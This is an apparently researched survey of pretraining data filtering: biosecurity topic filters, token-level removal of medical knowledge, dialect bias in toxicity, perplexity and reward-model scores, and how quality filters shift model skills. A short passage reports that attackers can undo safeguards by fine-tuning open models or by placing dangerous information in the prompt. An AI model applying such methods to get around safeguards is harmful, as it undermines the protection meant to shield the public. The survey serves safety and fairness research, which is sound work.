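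Other safety filters target a subject on purpose, for example to keep a model from learning how to make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much ordinary science developers lose by filtering this way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter for biology that could help an attacker.

The filter has two stages. It first checks each page against a blocklist of technical terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model extracted from papers on sensitive biology. If a page contains at least two of the terms, a classifier then decides whether it is really about the target subject. The stronger version skips the classifier and removes every page that the blocklist catches.

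The blocklist alone caught 8.42% of the pages in the main training set. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94%. By the classifier's judgment, then, about eight of every nine pages that the blocklist caught were not about dangerous biology:

1 − 0.94 / 8.42 ≈ 89%

The classifier could be wrong about some pages. For the main weak filter, the team set the threshold at 0.0105 to miss as few harmful pages as possible, accepting that it would remove more harmless ones.

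The classifier might also have relied on a spurious correlate, the format of a text, because its examples of dangerous biology were almost all scientific papers. It could then have missed the same information in another format. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each example as a lecture, an exam and an article, and added these versions to the training data. They also added harmless papers from biology and other fields, along with about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had caught and a language model had labelled.

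To measure the cost of filtering, they tested the trained models on sensitive biology and on general abilities. They could apply a different filter in the final phase of training, which used more scientific and instructional text. On the biology questions, guessing gives 25%:

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Sensitive biology | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
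| None | None | 39.7% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 30.4% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Every version of the filter removed most of the measured knowledge, with little loss in the general scores. The apparent gains in the last column come almost entirely from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's final word. Without LAMBADA, the unfiltered model averages 59.0% and the two models with the classifier average 59.2%. The blocklist alone lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, though the team found no clear loss outside biology.

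These tests could miss losses in narrow subjects. A filter that removes one page in twelve might remove a good deal of the text on farming, veterinary medicine or public health without changing MMLU scores much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may have effects that standard benchmarks don't measure.

In return, the filter gives unusually durable protection. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, and earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of sensitive biology text. But they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. Adding another safeguard to the filter helped against this, but none of the defenses the team tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with dangerous information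 in the prompt.

### Removing words instead of pages

A page-level filter has to keep or discard a whole news story about vaccine prices, even if only a few phrases in it are medical. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

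The researchers first needed labels for individual tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, to pick out 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label could then spread to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" could count as medical, not just "catheter". The researchers used these labels to train a small classifier, which then processed the training data. It used the words on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

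The language model either saw the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or saw a placeholder instead. To compare removing tokens with removing whole pages, Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured the harm to neighbouring subjects by how well each model predicted biology papers. For the same loss of medical ability, models predicted biology papers better when the filter removed tokens than when it removed whole pages.

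Token filtering also removed more medical ability than page-level filtering in the largest models. An unfiltered model could match the placeholder version on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 for page-level filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but had no visible effect on other subjects.

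Page-level filtering also made it harder to train a model to refuse only medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, but the model trained without the removed pages refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The placeholder model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Restoring the placeholder model's medical ability by fine-tuning took about 13 times as many tokens as it took for a model that had undergone unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

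The filter's accuracy strongly affects these results. The token classifier disagreed with its reference labels about 11% of the time, and when the researchers added random errors, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which still removes the target knowledge if the model is large enough. But this also removes more harmless text, and in the experiments, the models got worse at everything else.

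## Do the scores mark down dialect?

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Speakers of African American English, for example, may leave out "is", as in "he at home", or use "be" for something that happens regularly, as in "he be driving". They may also spell words as they pronounce them, such as "iont" for "I don't". Researchers usually compare African American English with the English of American offices and schools, which they call standard, mainstream or white-aligned. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, note that linguists contest the word "standard".

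The C4 blocklist removed African American English at a higher rate than white-aligned English, but the pages could also have differed in subject, length or swearing. A matched pair gives the same content in two dialects, so any difference in score should come from the dialect. This is the cleanest test available, provided that whoever writes the second version changes only the dialect.

### Toxicity labels and detoxified models

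In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to the labels that toxicity classifiers learn from. In several widely used hate-speech datasets, markers of African American English correlated with ratings of toxicity. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its writer identified as African American. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect, so part of the correlation came from annotators misreading the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

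Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, showed that language models can inherit this bias. They tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, all of which relied on comments labeled for toxicity. One of them, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it generates text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

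Those two figures concern identity words, but the team also tested dialect, using matched tweets. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English. Under GeDi, which steers the model with a second model trained on non-toxic text, the ratio rose with the strength of the steering and reached nearly 400 at an extreme setting. At the settings used for the main comparison, crowdworkers also found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations of prompts in African American English and were especially likely to wander off topic. None of the four detoxification methods filters pretraining data.

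In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4 using the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the documents that scored below each of three thresholds, the strictest of which kept 22% of the documents. Without filtering, the model's loss was higher on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned tweets, at 5.53 against 4.77 per token (perplexities of about 252 and 118). Filtering raised the loss on both groups of tweets, but more on those in African American English.

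The tweets weren't matched pairs, so they may have differed in subject as well as dialect. The strictest filter also made the model worse in general, raising its loss on C4 to roughly that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. Filtering out informal writing of every kind could account for some of the extra loss on African American English.

The same experiment shows why a toxicity classifier makes a poor judge of the result. Welbl and colleagues had the models continue tweets in each dialect, then scored the continuations:

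| Measure of toxicity | Model | African American English prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the classifier flags at least one of 25 continuations | Unfiltered | 72% | 59% |
| | Strictest filter | 22% | 14% |
| Average human rating, from 0 to 1 | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Human ratings showed no clear difference between the dialects, although the classifier's scores did. People also rated the filtered model's continuations as less toxic for both dialects, so the filter partly worked as its developers intended. The human ratings cover only 100 continuations per cell and have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

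A small rise in loss doesn't prove that the skew is small. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter on a model's outputs accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−(1/n) · ln ε

Suppose the filter lets through only 1% of what the model writes in a dialect. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token would rise by at most 4.6/100 = 0.046, which is easy to overlook even though the dialect has almost vanished from the output.

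### Sixteen pretraining filters

Deas and colleagues ran the broadest direct test of pretraining filters. They used a dialect detector to pick equal numbers of African American English and mainstream English texts from the RedPajama-v2 crawl. Of the 16 filters they tested, which included language identifiers, a toxicity classifier, and the classifiers from DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu, 13 were more likely to remove the African American English texts. Two of the three exceptions were trained to recognise Wikipedia.

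The team also ran the detector over whole training corpora:

| Corpus | Documents labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

According to the team's counts, the C4 blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled African American English. The share of documents with this label in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. If neither dialect nor anything correlated with it had affected the educational filter's results, the two shares would have been about equal.

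The detector is often wrong. It was trained on tweets, and when three native speakers checked its labels on C4, they found many lists of search terms and rappers' names. Among texts that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be African American English, the native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. The test of the 16 filters used the same 80% cutoff. If the detector did as badly on RedPajama-v2, most of the supposed dialect texts weren't in the dialect, and a filter could have rejected them for being keyword spam. The supposed dialect texts were also shorter, averaging 510 in length against 785. The lists of names might also explain why two Wikipedia classifiers favored these texts, since Wikipedia has many articles about musicians.

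Some of the text that filters remove may also poorly represent how African Americans write. Of the C4 texts in which the native speakers found features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The native speakers judged about 29% of the texts inappropriate for a language model to produce, and the proportion was higher before the blocklist was applied. However, they hardly agreed on which texts were inappropriate.

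Educational-value classifiers could also pick up a preference for mainstream English, because they copy ratings from language models, which rate dialects differently. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, and all of them rated African American English as less professional in tone. That is close to true by definition, because mainstream English is the variety people use at work. But 18 models also rated African American English as more toxic, 16 rated its speakers as less intelligent, and 14 rated the texts as less credible. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found larger differences when a model compared two dialects directly than when it rated each text alone, so ranking texts in pairs could make the problem worse. Neither study used the rating instructions behind FineWeb-Edu, so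 the claim that its classifier learned such a preference is still an inference.

### From embeddings to answers

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, followed matched pairs through the stages of building and using a language model. The pairs came from three collections: tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in mainstream English, passages that a program had rewritten in five dialects, and 1,200 reasoning problems in both mainstream and African American English. Yang trained no models and tested no pretraining filters, but several of the measurements bear on how filters and selectors work. These are the results for African American English, apart from those for reward models:

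| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | Matched texts had a similarity of 0.92 for tweets and above 0.98 for program-written pairs, against 0.41 for unrelated texts |
| Tokenisation | Tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word |
| Prediction by base models | Loss was 0.56 higher per token on the reasoning problems |
| Gradients | Matched problems had a similarity of 0.35, against 0.57 for unrelated mainstream problems |
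| Internal activity | A simple classifier could identify the dialect at least 99% of the time |
| Answers | Accuracy on the reasoning problems was 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower |

The tokeniser may split an unusual spelling into several pieces, but the way it splits a question can't explain most of the accuracy gap. When Yang gave nine models the text one character at a time, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. The models had still learned from ordinary tokens, so this test doesn't show whether tokenisation does harm during training.

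The embedding results suggest that dialect should barely affect an embedding selector's choices. The gradient results suggest that a gradient selector with target examples in mainstream English might choose an unrelated mainstream problem over the right problem in African American English. The gradients measure the direction of the change to the model, and two texts can push a model in different directions without either being hard to learn from, so the gradients don't by themselves support Yang's conclusion that dialect is harder for models to learn from. Problems of the same kind also share a layout and stock phrases, which would make the gradients of unrelated mainstream problems similar. Yang doesn't report the similarity of *unrelated* problems in different dialects, which would show how much the shared content affected the results.

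The clearest implication is for perplexity filters. Yang compared the perplexity of the program's rewrites with that of the mainstream originals, taking the median across models:

| Version of the passage | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Chicano English | 1.46 |
| Appalachian English | 2.10 |
| Mainstream English with 5% of characters replaced at random | 3.08 |
| African American English | 3.13 |
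| Indian English | 3.99 |
| Singaporean English | 4.92 |

For African American English, the ratio was 2.89 on the tweets and 1.65 on the reasoning problems. The Indian and Singaporean versions typically needed fewer tokens than the originals, so a high token count doesn't explain the higher perplexity.

Averaging over tokens may contribute to the higher perplexity of dialects that leave out "is". Suppose a ten-token sentence has an average log probability of −2, and "is" has a log probability of −0.2. Leaving out "is" changes the average to (−20 + 0.2)/9 = −2.2, which raises perplexity from 7.4 to 9.0 even if the other nine tokens are no harder to predict. In practice, the next word probably becomes harder to predict too.

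Ratios this large could make a filter remove much more dialect text. Suppose the logarithm of perplexity is normally distributed across mainstream pages with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer sets a limit that removes the 20% with the highest perplexity. If the same pages were in a dialect that multiplied perplexity by 1.65, the limit would remove 37% of them, rising to 59% if the dialect multiplied it by 2.89. These percentages depend on the assumed standard deviation. Yang also used modern language models, whereas many filters use a small model trained on Wikipedia. Such a model gives high perplexity to text that reads like speech, so its ratios for dialect are unlikely to be smaller.

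### Reward models

Reward models score responses to a question, and developers use them both to train chatbots and to choose training examples. Yang tested ten of them by putting each reasoning problem in both dialects and attaching the same correct answer. If dialect had no effect, the scores would have matched. For eight of the ten models, the average scores differed significantly, but the direction depended on the task:

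| Task | Score with mainstream question minus score with African American English question |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All of these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and they varied between closely related reward models. One, built on the base version of Llama 8B, favoured mainstream questions by 0.41, while another from the same developer, built on the instruction-tuned version, favoured African American English by 0.19.

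Low scores for individual dialect words don't seem to explain a dialect penalty. Yang tested this by having reward models score single tokens as answers to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. Some tokens, such as "wanna" and "lil", appeared only in the dialect versions of the texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in the mainstream ones. Across all the dialects, the dialect-only tokens scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher than the mainstream-only ones. For African American English alone, they scored higher with nine of the ten reward models.

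This doesn't mean that reward models favor dialect. "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English. But a fixed penalty on dialect words would lower the scores for those words, so it can't explain why questions in African American English scored higher on logic and planning. The same wording can raise or lower a score depending on the task, the answer and the reward model, which looks more like unreliable scoring than a consistent bias against dialect.

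This test changed the dialect of only the question, so it can't show how reward models treat answers written in dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested such answers on 17 reward models. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs a better answer with a worse one. They used rule-based programs to translate the prompts and answers into African American English by changing their grammar and spelling.

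All 17 reward models were worse at picking the better answer in African American English than in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in African American English it gave the higher score to the answer that provided the PIN. Such errors matter for data selection even if the average score doesn't change, because a developer would keep worse examples in the dialect than in mainstream English.

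All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream answers than to the translated versions, even when the prompt was in African American English. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. A chatbot trained with these scores would be rewarded for answering in mainstream English, though the team didn't train one. Lower accuracy on the dialect suits nobody, but a preference for mainstream answers may suit many users, and whether it is a fault depends on what they want. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English.

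### Translation errors in matched pairs

The preference for mainstream answers was much less consistent when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 matched pairs written by people, most of them tweets:

| Preference of the reward model | Machine-translated answers | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | 17 | 6 |
| African American English | 0 | 9 |
| No significant preference | 0 | 2 |

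The team suspects that the human-written pairs are too unlike normal reward-model data, because they are mostly social media posts and have no prompt. Translation could also explain the pattern. The African American English version is always the translation in the RewardBench pairs, whereas in the tweets it is the original and crowdworkers wrote the mainstream version. A reward model that gave lower scores to awkward translations, whatever their dialect, would tend to produce this pattern.

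The programs make mistakes. Speakers of African American English checked the grammar rules and found each one acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. But a long answer may trigger many rules. If each change were acceptable 91.4% of the time and errors were independent, an answer with ten changes would be free of errors only about 41% of the time (0.914¹⁰). The spelling rules scored 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer has "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model could reasonably mark down as a typo. The measured drop in accuracy also depends on the assumption that the better answer is still better after translation.

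Human translation brings different problems. Harvey and colleagues examined the collection of tweets that Xu and colleagues, Yang, and Mire and colleagues all used. Crowdworkers translated the tweets under instructions to correct punctuation, spell out abbreviations and remove emoticons, so the mainstream versions are more formal as well as being in another dialect. They were supposed to keep most swear words, yet in more than 10% of pairs the original has more swear words than the translation. If a toxicity classifier scores the originals higher, the swearing might be the reason, and missing punctuation might similarly affect the scores from a perplexity filter.

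Harvey and colleagues also warn against using language models for translation, because the models exaggerate a dialect's features. Ideally, they would have speakers of each dialect write the text. Otherwise, they recommend using rule-based programs grounded in linguistic data and having speakers check the output.

Evidence from German suggests that odd spelling doesn't fully explain bias against dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested which character traits models associate with a writer. It compared dialect with standard German in which a program had altered each word with 50% probability. For every trait except friendliness, all the large models showed a stronger bias against the dialect than against the altered text. However, the experiment measured stereotypes about writers, and a quality score might respond differently to altered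 text.

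## Which skills do models gain and lose under these filters?

A filter's lower score for a dialect or topic matters to a model's users only if it changes what the model can do. To test this, researchers filter the same text in different ways, train a model on each version and compare the results. Filtering mostly helps in these experiments. At ordinary research budgets, a good filter raises scores on knowledge tests, as the FineWeb-Edu classifier did on MMLU in Wettig and colleagues' experiments.

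A filter can help without looking for educational text. Godey and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. One used web text that no classifier had filtered, two used pages that the team's own classifier rated highly, and one used FineWeb-Edu. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the top 10% of pages by the team's classifier had the highest average scores on five tests. The team's classifier rates general quality and doesn't markedly favour exam-style pages. However, the five tests don't include MMLU, where an educational filter can help most.

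Filtering also helps with computer code. The developers of *SmolLM2* trained a separate classifier for each of 15 programming languages to recognise educational, well-documented code. They then continued training a partly trained model on either the original or the filtered code:

| Language | Share of tokens kept | Score with original code | Score with filtered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 43% | 20.7 | 25.6 |
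| C++ | 23% | 16.7 | 24.8 |
| JavaScript | 25% | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| Java | 92% | 17.6 | 22.7 |

Java gained as much as Python even though the Java filter removed only 8% of the tokens. Each model trained on all the languages together, so some of Java's gain may have come from better code in the other languages.

### FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM compared

Two filters can be equally good on average and still produce different skills. The *SmolLM2* team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, from DataComp-LM's filtered corpus, or from a mixture of the two. Everything else stayed the same. The averages in the last row are simple means of the six scores:

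| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DataComp-LM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DataComp-LM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday activities) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
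| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Average | 51.6 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on the three tests of academic knowledge, which is consistent with its classifier nearly quadrupling the share of science and technology pages. Models trained on DataComp-LM did better on the three tests of everyday reasoning. Its classifier raises the share of comment sections and forums, where people discuss ordinary situations, and *SmolLM2* attributes the difference to more varied, conversational text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also halves the share of pages about home and hobbies, and filtering with it lowered HellaSwag scores in Wettig and colleagues' experiments until they changed the mixture of topics.

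The two corpora also differ in how their developers cleaned the pages and removed duplicates, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference. The table includes no model trained on unfiltered text, so it can't show whether either filter made any skill worse.

The mixture with 60% FineWeb-Edu kept most of both corpora's strengths. But the mixture with 40% scored below both pure corpora on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA, by as much as 1.8 points. It's hard to see why mixing would cause this drop, so it is probably noise, and the 60% mixture's average lead of half a point could easily be noise too.

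### Cleaning and educational selection in German

An experiment in German helps separate the benefit of removing junk from the benefit of choosing educational text. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) tested whether strict filtering still helps in a language with much less web text than English. They scored 496 million German pages with three classifiers, which measured coherence regardless of subject, informativeness and educational quality. About 5% of the pages passed all three, leaving 28 billion tokens.

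They trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The random and coherent sets were large enough to use once, while the educational set had to repeat three times and the core 3.6 times:

| Test | Random pages | Coherent pages | Educational pages | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 27.1 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 29.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 41.1 | 42.7 | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.0 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 45.9 |
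| HellaSwag | 37.2 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.6 |
| Average, including ARC-Challenge | 34.4 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 39.2 |

Strict filtering with repetition gave the best results overall, but not on every test. Removing incoherent pages accounts for 3.3 points of the core's 3.9-point gain on HellaSwag, but only 1.6 points of its 9.5-point gain on ARC-Easy. The rest of the ARC-Easy gain came with the stricter filters, which did not improve LAMBADA scores. A developer who wants a model that can follow a story would do slightly better to train on the coherent pages than on the core. These differences may not be due entirely to the filters, because each set had its own tokeniser and the stricter sets contained longer documents.

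Models trained on the core scored an average of 4.9 points higher than models trained on random pages, and the gap grew to 5.1 points in models with 1 billion parameters. In a longer run, the smaller model repeated the core about seven times and still beat a model trained on new random pages throughout. The advantage also remained after fine-tuning on instructions. When language models judged the smaller models' answers, they accepted 14.4% from the core-trained model and 9.1% from the one trained on random pages.

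A strict filter can also lower scores. A model trained on another team's filtered German corpus averaged 33.1, below one trained on random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that team used to label and classify pages. The corpus's documents were also short, averaging 296 tokens compared with 786 for random pages, which may have hurt the model on LAMBADA, where it scored 29.8.

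### Quality and toxicity filters in 28 models

The most detailed separate tests of quality and toxicity filters are in an older paper, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters to study several choices about data, including both kinds of filter. They scored toxicity with the Perspective API and quality with the classifier used for Google's PaLM and GLaM models, whose reference corpus was Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the pages with the highest quality scores or the lowest toxicity scores.

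They fine-tuned each model to answer questions, then tested it on question sets from several fields. These are the changes relative to a model trained on all of C4, without its blocklist:

| Filter | Data left | All questions | Wikipedia | Books | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5% | +1.2% | −2.2% | +6.1% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% | −1.2% | −6.7% | +1.7% |
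| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1% | −5.0% | +2.1% | −2.2% |
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | +0.2% | −1.0% | +0.2% | −0.5% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% | −3.8% | −1.4% | −2.5% |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7% | +0.4% | +3.8% | +0.7% |

The mildest quality filter worked best, which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing the worst pages. Questions about books were the exception. Every quality filter made the models worse at them, and removing the highest-scoring pages made the models better. This is strange because the classifier's reference corpus included books. Conversely, the classifier gives biomedical papers low scores, yet filtering by its scores improved answers to biomedical questions. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single measure of quality can't predict which skills will improve.

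Toxicity filtering made the models worse at most kinds of question, even though the questions had nothing to do with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller amount of data may be responsible. That can't be the whole reason, because a quality filter that left 73% of the data raised the average score by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that left 76% lowered it by 2.0%. Removing the same amount of data at random would have shown how much of the loss came from quantity alone.

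This may be partly because toxic pages are often well written. In C4, pages with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as others and had higher quality scores. In the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, books contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources, but their quality scores are among the highest. Training without the books, which make up 7% of the data, lowered the average score on questions by 2.7%.

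Toxicity filtering also weakened the models' ability to recognise toxic language. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model to detect offensive or hateful text in three datasets. Models trained on heavily filtered data performed worst, and models trained with the inverse toxicity filter performed best on every dataset. A developer building a moderation tool would therefore have reason to keep toxic text in the training data.

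The filtered models did, however, write less toxic text. Some of this improvement may reflect the Perspective API's biases, such as its tendency to overrate the toxicity of dialect, because it both filtered the data and scored the models' output. Quality filtering had the opposite effects, improving recognition of toxic text by about 2% but making the models more likely to write it.

### Filtering too hard

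In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, stricter filters also left less data. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, avoided this problem by giving every model a 40-gigabyte training set and drawing on more of the crawl when the filter was stricter. He used GPT-3's random rule, with draws from a Pareto distribution. If the distribution starts at zero, a page with score s survives with probability

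P(keep) = 1 / (2 − s)^α

where a higher α makes the filter stricter. At α = 1, a page scoring 0.9 has a 91% chance of surviving and a page scoring 0.1 has a 53% chance. At α = 8, the chances are 47% and 0.6%. The high-scoring page goes from being 1.7 times as likely to survive to 79 times as likely, so a spurious correlate that raises the score matters far more under the stricter filter.

Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on data from six filter settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of pages. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. The strictest setting wasn't the best for almost any task. The best setting varied between tasks, and several tasks showed no clear trend because the models scored close to chance.

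Gao suspected Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. His filter had learned to recognise pages that Reddit users link to. As the filter became stricter, the share of book-like text stayed level until about 60% of pages were being discarded and then fell sharply, whereas it should have risen if the filter were selecting for quality. Text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. Book-like text declined before scores on LAMBADA did, whose passages come from novels, and medical text declined slightly before the main drop in scores on a medical test.

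This may also help explain the loss on book questions in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, though nobody measured the share of book-like text in their filtered data. The point at which a filter becomes too strict differs between classifiers. FineWeb-Edu's filter discards about 92% of its source data, close to Gao's strictest setting, and models trained on the remaining data still do well on exams.

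### Quality scores for images and questions

A quality filter may have little left to remove from data that people have already checked carefully. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 200 public datasets of images, questions and answers into 24 million samples. It used language models to rate each exchange from 1 to 5 on formatting, the relevance of the answer, whether the question needs the image, and how well the image supports the question.

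Wiedmann and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters on data rated above various thresholds. Filtering by one of the four ratings generally gave no improvement, and when they required high scores on all four, the model trained on the full dataset did best. They limit their conclusion to these particular ratings and note that other selection methods have worked.

Their analysis of the ratings suggests two reasons for the failure. Formatting was already good, with 97% of exchanges rated 4 or 5, and the two image-related measures mostly distinguished between kinds of task. Questions about charts and tables tended to score lower on needing the image, while captions and general questions tended to score lower on how well the image supports the question. A filter that required high ratings on both would remove examples from both groups, so it would change the mixture of tasks much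 as an educational filter changes the mixture of topics. This explanation is an inference, since the team didn't repeat the test with the mixture held fixed.

### Cultural knowledge and English captions

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, directly measured a loss of cultural knowledge in image models trained only on images with English captions, a common practice. This is a language filter and not a quality score, but Hong and colleagues found that CLIP scores also favour English captions, so the results are relevant to quality filters too.

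The team trained CLIP-style models on 10 billion image-caption pairs each. One set of models used only pairs with English captions, and another used pairs from the whole web, with the captions translated into English. Translation kept the language of the captions constant, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of where the images and captions came from:

| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
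|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (recognising objects) | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO (finding a photo's caption) | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects around the world | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Guessing a photo's country | 23.2% | 36.5% |

The filter raised scores on the two standard benchmarks and lowered them on all the others in the table. All five differences are statistically significant over three training runs. In one example, the English-only model labeled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. Accuracy on household objects fell more for poorer homes, and the gap between the richest and poorest households was 32.5 points with English-only training, compared with 27.4 with worldwide training.

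Pouget and colleagues repeated the comparison after applying a quality filter that removed about 60% of the pairs, and found the same pattern. They had trained the filter's model on worldwide data, so it was less likely than CLIP to penalise foreign captions. The trade-off is partly avoidable. A model trained on worldwide pairs for the first five sixths of training and on English pairs for the rest scored 70.3% on ImageNet and 45.9% on landmarks. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet and beat it on landmarks.

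In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) observed that quality filtering with CLIP may reduce the cultural diversity of the data. They also found that scores on common Western-centred benchmarks stopped improving much at 100 billion examples, while scores on tests of cultural diversity gained more.

### Losses that standard benchmarks miss

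A benchmark average can hide a large loss in a narrow skill. Suppose one question in 50 depends on the skill, and the model's accuracy on those questions falls from 60% to 30%. The average then falls by only

30 / 50 = 0.6 points

which is smaller than some of the unexplained differences in the *SmolLM2* comparison. Many benchmarks don't test such skills at all. MMLU and ARC, for instance, ask a model to choose an answer to a question in standard English. They don't show whether it can follow a conversation in dialect, knows which bus goes to the local hospital, or can write a good story.

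A benchmark can fail to detect a lost skill even when it seems to cover the right subject. Pouget and colleagues also tested their models on photos from 36 language regions, captioned by native speakers. They found no significant difference between English-only and worldwide training when they used English or translated captions. Many of the photos from non-Western countries seemed to have been taken by tourists, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

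Fine-tuning can also hide losses. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on examples of the task before testing it, which may have restored some of the skills the filters had removed. They therefore measured only the losses that remained after fine-tuning.

More targeted measurements give mixed results. Toxicity filtering hurt models' performance most on African American English in Welbl and colleagues' experiments, but quality filters did not lower scores on Sabolčec and colleagues' test of regional knowledge.

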